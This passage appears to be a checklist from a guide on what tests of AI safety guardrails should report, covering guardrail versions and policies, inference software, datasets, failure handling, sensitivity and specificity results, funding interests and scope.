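- **Guardrails:** the version and test date of each one, the full policy and prompt, the input and output limits, and the threshold.
- **Software:** the program that ran each open-weight model. Verma cites a study in which changing only this program moved the success rate of jailbreaks by 8.9 points.
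- **Controls:** which parts of the wrapper were the same for every guardrail, and which differences remained.
- **Data:** the dataset version, the number and length of safe and unsafe inputs, and any overlap with training data.
- **Failures:** how many inputs led to truncation, refusals, errors or unreadable outputs, and how the tester scored them.
- **Results:** sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, the gains and losses on individual messages, and the variation between repeated runs.
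- **Interests:** who paid for the test, who configured the competing products, and whether any of the testers sell one of them.
- **Scope:** the kinds of messages, languages and attacks to which the result doesn't apply.
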